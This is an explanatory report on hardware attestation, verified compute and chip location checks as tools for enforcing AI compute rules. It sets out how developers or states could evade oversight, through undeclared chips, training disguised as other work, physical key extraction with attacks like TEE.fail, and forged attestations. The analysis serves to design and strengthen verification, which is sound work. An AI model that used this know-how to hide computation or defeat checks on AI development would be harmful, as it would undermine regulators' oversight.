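# Hardware attestation, verified compute and attribution of AI use as lasting tools of AI governance

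## What has to be proved, and against whom

Hardware attestation, verified compute and attribution of AI use are techniques for checking whether the people who build and run AI follow the rules. Hardware attestation identifies a chip and the software it has loaded. Verified compute lets an outsider check what a declared computation consisted of. Attribution ties an AI system's output or action to a model, an account and a responsible person. All three draw on computer security, and proposals for international use also draw on arms control. The field is young, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, identified only a handful of papers between 2023 and 2025 that dealt directly with verifying rules on the most advanced AI.

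### One rule and three facts

A simple rule would be that nobody may carry out a training run above a stated amount of computation without giving notice. The European Union already has a version of this rule. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers book their chips well before they train, so the Commission tells them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to estimate the total before the main run starts. The notice gives that figure to two significant digits and explains how the developer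 arrived at it. A developer that fails to notify risks a fine.

The developer supplies every number in the notice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the same reliance on self-reported figures in the EU, in Britain and in the United States under its 2023 executive order (revoked in January 2025). None of the three had an independent technical way to check the figures.

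A regulator would start by calculating total computation, which is the number of chips times the speed of each times how long they run. Assume, for illustration, that one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then 3,000 chips need about 96 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer that wants to appear to stay below a 10²⁵ threshold can leave 1,000 chips out of its declaration, or declare all 3,000 and claim that they spent 60 of the days on weather simulation. It can also rent the chips through another company and pass the finished model to little-known customers, so that the regulator finds the model in use but cannot tell who is responsible for it.

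Those lies concern three different facts: which machine did the computing, what it computed, and who used the result. Hardware attestation covers the first with a statement of the chip's identity and software, signed by a key inside the chip. Verified compute covers the second by letting somebody else check the developer's declaration of the model, code, data and amount of computing. Attribution at the point of use covers the third. It matters even for a rule about training, because continuing duties apply to models above the EU threshold, including the reporting of serious incidents, and an incident report is of little help if nobody can tell which model caused the trouble or who was operating it.

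None of these facts is enough on its own. A chip with a proven identity can still run a forbidden job, and complete records of one job provide no evidence about a second cluster elsewhere.

### Training and inference

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds a batch of data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference means running the model to answer a request, which does not change the weights.

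Training and inference give a verifier rather different things to check. A training run is one long chain of steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced, and developers save snapshots (checkpoints) along the way that an auditor can later compare. Inference consists of an enormous number of short computations for different customers, most of them unrelated to each other.

The notice rule counts only training compute, which leaves some gaps. Ansari points out that extra compute at inference can change how dangerous a model is without adding to the training total, and that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset) typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. The European Commission partly addresses this by treating whatever the same developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the model's lifecycle, and by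 asking developers below the threshold to keep counting, but the total still excludes inference.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A few cryptographic tools recur in nearly every proposal, and it is worth having them straight before going further.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same string, a tiny change gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. Nobody can work back from the string to the input either, unless the input is easy enough to guess that an outsider can hash every plausible value and look for the match. People who hash guessable data therefore mix in a long random number first.

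A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since. If the private key is stored inside a chip where the chip's owner cannot read it, the chip can sign statements about itself. A valid signature does not show that the message is true.

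A commitment is a hash that the developer hands over in advance. Suppose a developer keeps four training records, A, B, C and D. It hashes each record, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results into one string, the root. The regulator receives only the root. Months later, the regulator asks to see C. The developer supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The regulator recomputes the root from these and compares it with the one on file. If the developer has altered even a single digit of C, the roots differ. Records A, B and D stay secret. This structure, called a Merkle tree, scales well because the developer needs to supply only about twenty hashes to open one record out of a million.

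*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes the general property that after committing, the prover can no longer change the data but can still open it at chosen positions. This is useful when the prover has to commit before learning what will be checked. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for auditing training that one party does for another, the provider posts its roots after training and only then learns which stretches of the run the auditors will examine, so it cannot alter the records for those stretches. *Training Witnesses* (2026) has the developer commit during the run itself to the weights, the data and the internal state of the training algorithm, with a different fingerprint for each. A full transcript of every step would be too long to make or check.

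The verifier does not need to check many records, because the developer cannot predict which ones it will pick. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier opens *k* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a design that hashes all traffic in and out of a data centre. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records, however much traffic there is. But if only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks will detect it only about 0.3% of the time. Random checks therefore work well for rules about bulk quantities, such as total compute, but poorly for rules that a single forbidden request would break.

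A commitment fixes a record, but the record may have been false from the start. Someone still has to check it against what the machines did, and no developer would accept the obvious method of giving the verifier the weights and data. An early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), lets the verifier hold only hashes. The checks run on the real files in a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster reports whether the developer passed.

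### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues give the breakdown that later work has picked up. They began from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and took the words prover and verifier from computer security. The prover may be a company or, under a treaty, a state that answers for the companies on its territory. It first declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. The verifier then has four claims to check, which the authors number as follows:

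- 1A: the declared uses are accurate. If the developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations on a given dataset, the run really took that much and used that data.
- 1B: the declared uses comply. A developer may report everything honestly and still break the rule, for instance by openly declaring a large deployment that lacked a required approval and hoping nobody notices.
- 2A: nobody is making large undeclared use of declared clusters. The sixty days of "weather simulation" belong here.
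- 2B: there are no large undeclared clusters.

If all four hold, it follows logically that no large violation is possible, because every large use of AI chips is either declared or not, and happens either on a declared cluster or on another one. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues do not tie the definition to any particular chip, because today's industrial hardware may later become a consumer product.

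The breakdown is mostly useful for finding the weak point. A prover who intends to cheat will do it wherever detection is least likely. A regime with a 95% chance of catching cheats on three of the claims and a 20% chance on the fourth is therefore roughly a 20% regime, however much its builders spent on the first three. (A patient cheat might also combine small violations of several claims into a large one. The authors suggest setting the threshold for each claim lower than the overall one, perhaps at half.)

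At present the weak point looks like 2B. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem slightly differently, into keeping monitored chips from misuse, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. It argues that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips fails first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. It cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to an owning company, but the facilities it had located held only 15% of them. Epoch used public sources and looked only for big sites, so a state with inspectors and intelligence services should do better. Still, the paper compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they concentrate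 on monitored chips, where the problem is easiest to handle.

Of the three facts, the identity of the machine bears on claims 2A and 2B, and the content of the computation bears on 1A, 1B and 2A. None of the four claims covers the third fact, who uses the result. Baker and colleagues use "attribution" more narrowly, to mean determining whether a cloud company or its customer is to blame for a violation, and whether a government stands behind it. They propose a duty to report, under which a cloud company looks complicit if it should have noticed a violation and stayed silent. That may work for a cluster of 3,000 chips, but it will not identify a person who told an AI agent to break into a server, which takes very little compute. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use, which most of their methods do not cover. Attribution at the point of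 use is meant to cover such cases, and it needs a different kind of evidence from compute accounting.

### Who might cheat

How strong these checks must be depends on who is trying to beat them. The likely attacker here owns the machine and can take it apart, unlike in ordinary cloud security, where the attacker is an outsider. Ansari separates three cases.

A company that wants to avoid reporting duties or licence fees will mostly attack the software. It may alter a chip's firmware where protection is weak, or disguise training as another kind of workload. Signed firmware and a hardware root of trust (a key and fixed code in the chip that its later security claims depend on) can in principle stop much of this, and high-end chips already have both in some form. But Nvidia built these features into its H100 chip for cloud customers who share machines, and they do not protect the chip from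 someone who can physically probe it.

A well-funded group outside any government, working somewhere with lax authorities, may well be able to attack chips physically. It can buy equipment to infer a secret key from a chip's power draw or radio emissions, or to disturb the supply voltage at the moment the chip checks a licence. Some proposals scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip, each with around 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have enough room for defences against such attacks.

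A state can do all of this and more. Its laboratories can open a chip and rewire individual circuits with a focused ion beam. This is slow, and a prover who wants to hide the run in the example would have to defeat thousands of chips, unless one stolen secret works on all of them. The more serious danger from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, because it would be in every chip of the production run and owners could not patch it afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against such a highly capable adversary.

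These tiers are Ansari's reading of the published literature, not the result of attacks on working governance hardware, which did not exist for the most ambitious designs.

The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, because a rival state that inspects a data centre could steal the weights it came to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this tension between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements. Satellites and spies, which need no permission, reveal little about what a computer is calculating, so checks on the content of AI work need the prover's cooperation. The prover will want checks of its own in return. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it can confirm that only hashes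 leave the building.

### Leaving a trace

A tamper-proof device prevents tampering, while a tamper-evident one may fail to prevent it but keeps a mark that an inspector can find later, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. Baker and colleagues ask only for the weaker property in a chip's software protections, which must be impractical to disable in secret. Unless the chip is also tamper-proof, inspectors have to check at random for marks of tampering.

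Ansari argues that protection for AI hardware has to make cheating by a state visible, as nuclear safeguards do, whereas for companies and private groups it has to make cheating cost more than complying. The IAEA cannot physically stop a state from diverting uranium. It keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, runs remote surveillance, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images so that a diversion would leave signs. A refusal to cooperate can also count as a sign. The IAEA reports apparent violations to governments, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

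The argument is sound for deterrence, but it depends on how quickly inspectors find the tampering. The 3,000 chips in the example finish in about 96 days, so an inspector who comes once a year might not find the broken seal until the model has been in use for months. Tamper-evidence is also less useful for chips meant to block a forbidden computation rather than report it, because once the block is broken, the computation can run before anyone finds the damage. Ansari also sets out limits to the nuclear analogy. Chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, and the nuclear safeguards system took decades to build. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, whereas a state that has diverted uranium still has to keep it somewhere.

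### What "durable" means

A check that works at launch may not work five years later. Harack and colleagues therefore designed their proposals around deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms will get much more out of the same chips. Here, a mechanism is durable if it passes all five tests based on similarly pessimistic assumptions.

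1. *A change of political will.* A new government repeals the rule, or a company drops its policy. Does the mechanism go on producing evidence, or does it stop with the mandate? The American reporting duties of October 2023 lasted fifteen months.
2. *Cheaper training.* Developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, or train across scattered sites over ordinary internet links. Does the mechanism still catch the runs that matter?
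3. *Freely copied weights.* Anyone can download a capable model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall it. Can the mechanism still establish anything about how people use that model?
4. *Chips outside the scheme.* Some chips are too old to have the necessary features, some reach their buyers through smugglers, and some come from manufacturers that never joined. How much computing power can gather there before the mechanism stops mattering?
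5. *Broken cryptography.* Somebody extracts a signing key, or a quantum computer defeats the signature scheme. Can operators switch to new keys and algorithms on installed chips, or do they have to replace the chips? The test covers old records too, since a developer who can construct a second file with the same hash can swap it for one that it committed to years before.

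## Attesting a chip and the software it runs

Proving which machine did the computing is the part of the problem that existing products address, although chip makers built them for cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server wants assurance that the cloud company cannot read its patients' records, and an AI developer wants the same assurance for its model weights. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry standards body, describes what attestation needs besides a device that can sign statements about itself. The maker issues a certificate that the device's key is genuine, and a verifier compares the signed claims with a policy. The verifier must also control something that the device's owner wants, because attestation does nothing for security if the verifier merely files the results where nobody reads them.

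### A confidential server

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each acting as a separate computer for one customer. The hypervisor, the program that divides the server's memory among them, can normally read all of that memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. An older Intel product, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. All three are trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor isolated from the machine's operator.

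Most AI computation happens on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA first offered this in 2023 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The server also needs a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, because the GPU extends the boundary that this processor sets up. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks outside access to a region of its own memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine. Data inside that region are unencrypted because the GPU has to compute on them.

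### One attestation from start to finish

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs perform attestation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the missing detail for the H100 by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing what they found with the company's patents. The following description of an attestation combines their account of the GPU with the usual design of a confidential virtual machine.

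1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on the GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key. No software on the server can read the secret key.
2. When the server powers on, the GPU starts with code that nobody can alter after manufacture. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware (the chip's low-level control software) before running it, and each piece then checks the next. Firmware without a valid signature does not run. Engineers call this secure boot.
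3. The GPU also hashes what it loads, and each such hash is a measurement. It combines the burned-in secret with some of the measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The processor measures the virtual machine in a similar way, adding the hash of each boot stage to a running record.
4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. Without this, an operator could save a good report today and submit it again after changing the software.
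5. The GPU returns a report with the random number, 64 measurement records and the version numbers of its firmware and driver, and signs the report with the attestation key. The processor signs its own report on the virtual machine.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, since a corrupted driver might supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It then checks the signature on the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct measurements for those versions, and compares the two. A single mismatch fails the GPU.
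7. Only if everything passes does the verifier, or a key server acting for it, release a secret into the virtual machine. Usually this is the key that decrypts the model's weights. Without it, the operator has a working server and an unreadable file.

The two reports must also be tied together, or an operator could pair a good GPU report from one server with a good processor report from another. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the company Tinfoil does this. A small program starts first inside the virtual machine, fetches the GPU's report, enforces the declared configuration, and adds the results to the report that the processor signs. The processor has also measured this program, so a remote verifier can confirm which program produced those results. Intel runs a service that accepts both reports at once, but it evaluates only the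 processor's report and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA.

Step 7 is awkward for a regulator enforcing the notice rule, because the regulator holds no secret that the developer needs. A developer that trains its own model on its own machines already has the weights and the code. The law would have to create the incentive to submit valid reports, for instance by treating a missing or failed report as a violation, or by requiring a complete set of reports before approving the model for sale.

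### From eight GPUs to thousands

The procedure for attesting a single GPU is the same on the newer Blackwell generation as on Hopper, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. The generations differ when a job needs several GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Hopper mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine but leaves the links between them unencrypted. Blackwell also encrypts those links, for up to eight GPUs. In both cases, the verifier has more to check than with a single GPU. On eight-GPU Hopper systems, the attestation also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs, since all traffic between the GPUs passes through them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the later Rubin platform as supported.

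A large training run uses many servers. The 3,000 chips in the earlier example would fill 375 eight-GPU servers, and a verifier would receive 375 processor reports and 3,000 GPU reports. The standard procedure does not show whether those servers worked on the same run or whether others joined in. Data passing between servers also leaves the protected boundary, so the software inside the virtual machines has to encrypt it.

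At this scale, even rare false alarms add up. If one report in a thousand fails because of a software bug, each round of 3,000 produces about three failures with no cheating behind them. The Trusted Computing Group treats this as a top operational concern, because the largest AI machines need almost every component working and one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected. An inspectorate that investigated every failure would be kept busy by bugs, but if it got used to ignoring failures, it could miss a cheat.

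### What a passing result proves

Passing all the checks establishes only that, after the verifier sent its challenge, someone with a key that NVIDIA certified signed measurements that match firmware NVIDIA has approved, and that someone with a key that Intel or AMD certified did the same for the starting contents of a virtual machine. As long as the keys have never left their chips, the signers are genuine chips in a known state.

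A valid attestation doesn't show that the software is acceptable, since a program written to train a forbidden model also has a hash. Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash is meaningful only when something real, such as an audit, backs it. A reviewer has to read the source code, compile it and get the same hash as the one in the attestation. Gloria Z notes that the hashes often don't match, because small differences between build machines produce slightly different programs, and that many teams instead rely on a trusted build service to certify which code went into which program. To keep the reviewing manageable, Trusted Computing Group suggests that a software vendor undergo one audit on which all its customers rely, or that operators publish every program they deploy in a log that nobody can rewrite afterwards. Such a log stops an operator from secretly swapping in another program,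 though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed the published one.

A hash can also leave out things that matter, such as settings and start-up options that can change what a program does. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem in its audit of the design of WhatsApp's private AI service. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar found similar gaps in Venice, a commercial AI service for which he had written a checking tool. Its gateway assembled its code at start-up instead of running a fixed program that the processor had measured. The attestation did not settle whether an administrator's login key was present inside the protected environment. The measurements did not cover the serving software or the model's weights. Bednar still considers this better evidence than a promise not to keep logs, and for a privacy-minded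 customer it may well be. But it would leave out what matters most to a regulator, because a verifier could confirm the chips and still not know which model they were running.

Attestation describes the machine at one moment, and NVIDIA's product literature describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the virtual machine's operating system, the earlier result does not change. Repeating attestation helps only partly, because the GPU will return the same firmware measurements even if a program inside the virtual machine now behaves differently.

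The largest gap for governance is that attestation doesn't cover the rest of the data centre. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine without any monitoring software, and that the first would have no information about it. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and accounts for 99% of their work. Gloria Z roughly estimates that the remaining 1% would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. Attestation can therefore support the accuracy of a declaration (claim 1A), but it does almost nothing to reveal undeclared work on a declared cluster (claim 2A). A standard attestation report also omits where the chip is and how much work it has done, which need separate mechanisms.

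Even specialists don't know everything that happens inside the boundary. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read every control register visible to the server on an H100, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, as NVIDIA's design intends, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what most of them are for. The researchers also found that some of the information accompanying commands to the GPU travelled unencrypted, and they could not assess one major data path because its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. An outside verifier therefore has to trust NVIDIA about a good part of the system, although none of these findings amounts to a known way of forging an attestation.

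### Systems in use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. Gloria Z groups it with designs from Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that are already in production and work in a similar way. The app on the user's device checks the server's attestation, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the attested environment, so the company running the service cannot read the request. Apple publishes the software for its production servers and records each release in a public log, and the device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in that log. This partly meets Trusted Computing Group's request for a reviewed hash.

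Services like these help regulators by making checks routine. Gloria Z argues that an auditor could request the same attestations that users' apps already check, without seeing anybody's data. The software could also, for example, pass every request through a safety filter or log total computation. The same hardware can support signed records of what an AI agent did. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a particular weakness because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. Trusted Computing Group considers it a benefit when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because they would have to collude to cheat. Private Cloud Compute should protect well against an intruder or a rogue employee, but it is harder to rely on if the suspect is Apple.

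Slow performance used to be a standard objection to confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran identical jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while unmodified software lost 30–40% in the bad cases. Most of the difference came from how the software hands work to the GPU. Each hand-over takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and default settings break the work into many small pieces. In a test program with about 181 hand-overs per step, a step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as a single piece reduced that ratio to 1.04.

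Training slowed by 10–13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. That would add ten days to two weeks to the 96-day run in the earlier example, and possibly more, since Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. A cloud customer may accept a slowdown of a few per cent for privacy during inference, but a developer that trains on its own machines has less reason to accept a two-week delay unless a rule requires it.

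NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports performance losses of 1.0–7.5% for inference on the newer B300, depending on how many requests the server handles at once. That broadly agrees with the figures for the B200, although both sources are companies with products to sell (Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market). Both measured only the loss of performance and did not test whether the protection works.

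The most direct attempt to turn step 7 into a control over AI models is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is for developers who must send their weights to machines they do not control. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The weights arrive encrypted. The customer's workload asks a key server for a single-use challenge, and the attestation ties that challenge to a measurement of the workload and to a temporary key used to deliver the weights' decryption key. The server checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key so that only this workload can open it. The developer can withdraw access later if the agreed conditions no longer hold. In principle, a regulator could require that a model's key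 go only to machines that run an approved safety filter.

OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But its public demonstration runs the key server and the workload together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite use synthetic root certificates, and the suite skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them confirms the protocol's logic, but a developer still has to test the hardware it plans to use. No test suite can protect against an attacker who has extracted a genuine key from a chip, because signatures made with that key are valid and the key server cannot distinguish them from the chip's own.

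### Three physical attacks

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of academics published three attacks that demonstrated this limit. All three require physical access to the server but no expensive equipment. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, using a device that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for these two attacks. The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then produced TEE.fail, which works on servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that it costs under $1,000.

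| Attack | Products affected | Guarantee that failed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: secrecy and integrity of protected memory. AMD: detection of an altered virtual machine through attestation | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Secrecy of protected memory, including attestation keys | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Secrecy of attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

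TEE.fail matters most for AI because it affects the products that confidential GPUs depend on. NVIDIA's scheme relies on the confidential virtual machine. With keys from the processor, the researchers could run AI workloads outside any protection and still pass attestation, without having to break the GPU. This would be useful to a company that wanted to hide the content of a training run from a regulator.

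The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks were outside the scope of their designs, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position for the later attack. Intel also said that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to a memory-protection setting on its newer processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but did not offer it as a defence against WireTap. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

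This position is defensible for cloud customers, because they can choose a provider with guarded buildings, but it fits poorly with some of the marketing. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 lists protection against "basic physical attacks" among its goals and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. An attack using a $1,000 device made from off-the-shelf parts is hard to call sophisticated. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide entry for people securing AI systems, repeats a digital-asset company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access. Anyone commissioning a verification system should ask vendors to state in writing which physical attacks they exclude.

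### When the owner is the adversary

A machine's owner can attack it more easily than a remote intruder, who has to get past someone else's defences, risks an alarm with every probe and rarely touches the hardware. The owner can buy spare servers of the same model and practise on them for months. It controls the power, the network, the hypervisor and the staff rota, and it decides which machines a visitor sees and when software is updated. In an ordinary data centre, locked cages and cameras protect the customer from a rogue employee, but they don't protect against the owner, who owns them too. Gloria Z therefore counts physical key extraction among the easier options for a state that wants to cheat on a treaty.

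An owner with a working attestation key can sign false statements for as long as the verifier accepts the key, even from a machine the verifier has never seen, whereas a thief who steals one customer's data from one server gains only that data. The owner may therefore need to open far fewer servers than it wants to hide.

Physical protection would have to make up for what the chips lack. In its reply, Intel advises those who rely on attestation to learn how the machines are physically protected, and notes that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A verifier could build on this with a register that links each chip's certificate to a specific server and rack. Inspectors would then close each server in an enclosure, fit a seal with a pattern that is hard to copy, photograph the seal, and check it against the photograph on later visits. A stricter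 enclosure would erase the keys when opened, as the hardware modules that banks use to store their keys can.

Such measures would make cheating considerably harder, but only with strict procedures. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes an account that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, so a seal has to record even a brief opening. Data centres also have legitimate reasons to open servers, such as replacing failed parts. If 1% of the 375 servers in the example needed a repair each month, the verifier would have to supervise about four openings a month or accept that each was a chance to tamper unobserved. Sealing also has to begin early. An owner that receives the servers a week before the inspectors arrive could extract the keys in that time, and the attestations would then be worthless even if the owner cooperated fully afterwards and the seals stayed intact. The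 safest arrangement is probably to seal the servers at the factory or, where the hardware allows it, to have the chips generate new keys under supervision once they are in their enclosures.

Inspectors would still need to open some servers at random and look for added parts. This would catch crude tampering, but probably not tampering by a highly capable state. Enclosures and seals seem most promising for companies and for states with moderate means, especially if the penalty for a broken seal is heavy.

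### Who holds the keys

Even when a server is perfectly sealed, attestation depends on the honesty of its manufacturers. NVIDIA runs the services that check its GPUs' reports, publish the correct measurements and list revoked certificates. A verifier can check the reports on its own computers, but it still needs the root certificate, correct measurements and revocation list from NVIDIA. Verifiers likewise depend on Intel or AMD for the processor.

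This gives a signing authority considerable power. Anyone who can use a vendor's signing keys, or persuade the vendor to certify a new key, can in principle produce valid attestations of any software without owning a chip. The vendor can also revoke a compliant machine's certificate, which would make its owner appear to be in breach.

Bednar thinks Intel is unlikely to collude with the services he examined, because they are small companies and Intel would risk its reputation for very little by giving one of them a certificate to sign whatever it liked. This argument is convincing for small companies but much weaker if the request comes from the chip vendor's own government, which may be able to compel the vendor to cooperate and forbid it to disclose that it did. Trusted Computing Group similarly concedes that a hash customers cannot interpret gives them no meaningful assurance if a state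 forces their cloud provider to deploy compromised software.

How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies. If an American agency wants to check a foreign buyer of NVIDIA chips, the keys belong to companies under its jurisdiction, and the main danger is that the buyer extracts them. If the European Commission wants to check an American developer, it has to assume that Washington will not interfere on the developer's behalf, which may be reasonable for a notice rule in peacetime. If China wants to verify an American promise to limit training, it would have to accept signatures that the American government might be able to order the companies to produce. China is unlikely to do that, and the United States would be equally unwilling to rely on attestation from Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

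Vendors can also fail without any bad intent. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, records that Google found a flaw in February 2025 in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's instructions. AMD had used an insecure hash, which made it possible to load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP. A treaty partner who discovered such a flaw first might prefer to keep quiet about it. (Replacing broken keys and algorithms on chips already installed is a separate difficulty.)

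Gloria Z calls the vendors' control of the keys the hardest part of TEEs to accept, and discusses several ways to reduce it. If signatures were required from more than one party, a forger would need all of them. For example, a server could carry a second security chip from a manufacturer in another country. Physically unclonable functions derive a key from tiny random variations in the silicon, so the vendor does not have to generate and insert it. Any government can read open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some of these designs are already in commercial products. However, reading a design does not show that a factory followed it, and fabrication is still largely closed to outsiders. The two sides of a treaty would have to inspect the factory together, or each pick chips at random from the production line and take them apart.

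## Enforcing location and licence rules on the chip

Export law depends heavily on where a chip is, but a standard attestation does not include location. The United States requires a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade this rule by buying chips in countries where the sale is legal and shipping them on. Engineers have proposed two kinds of function that would help to enforce such rules after a sale. One reports a chip's location to an outsider. The other, licensing, stops or slows the chip unless somebody renews its permission to run. Both are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to an AI chip that report on its use or restrict it. Location reporting already works in a rough form, but licensing is still almost entirely a proposal.

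### Distance from delay

A location check needs a server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with the same kind of key it uses for attestation and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives. Since the signal can't travel faster than light, the elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be.

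Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels at most about 2,000 km in total, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on identifying rented GPUs, gives the general formula that the distance is at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed.

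The owner can delay an answer to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive early. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is evidence of very little, because the chip may be in a forbidden country or nearby with a bad connection. A workable rule must require the owner to show that the chip quickly answered a landmark in the permitted region.

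Suppose an owner declares that its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia that faces Singapore. If they are, a landmark in Singapore might receive a chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 200 km of the landmark. From Guangzhou in southern China, about 2,600 km away, the fastest possible reply through fibre would take 26 milliseconds, so the test easily distinguishes the two places. It would work much less well in northern Vietnam, where a circle of 200 km around a landmark in Hanoi includes part of China. The time the chip spends computing the signature also makes the test less precise, because each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius.

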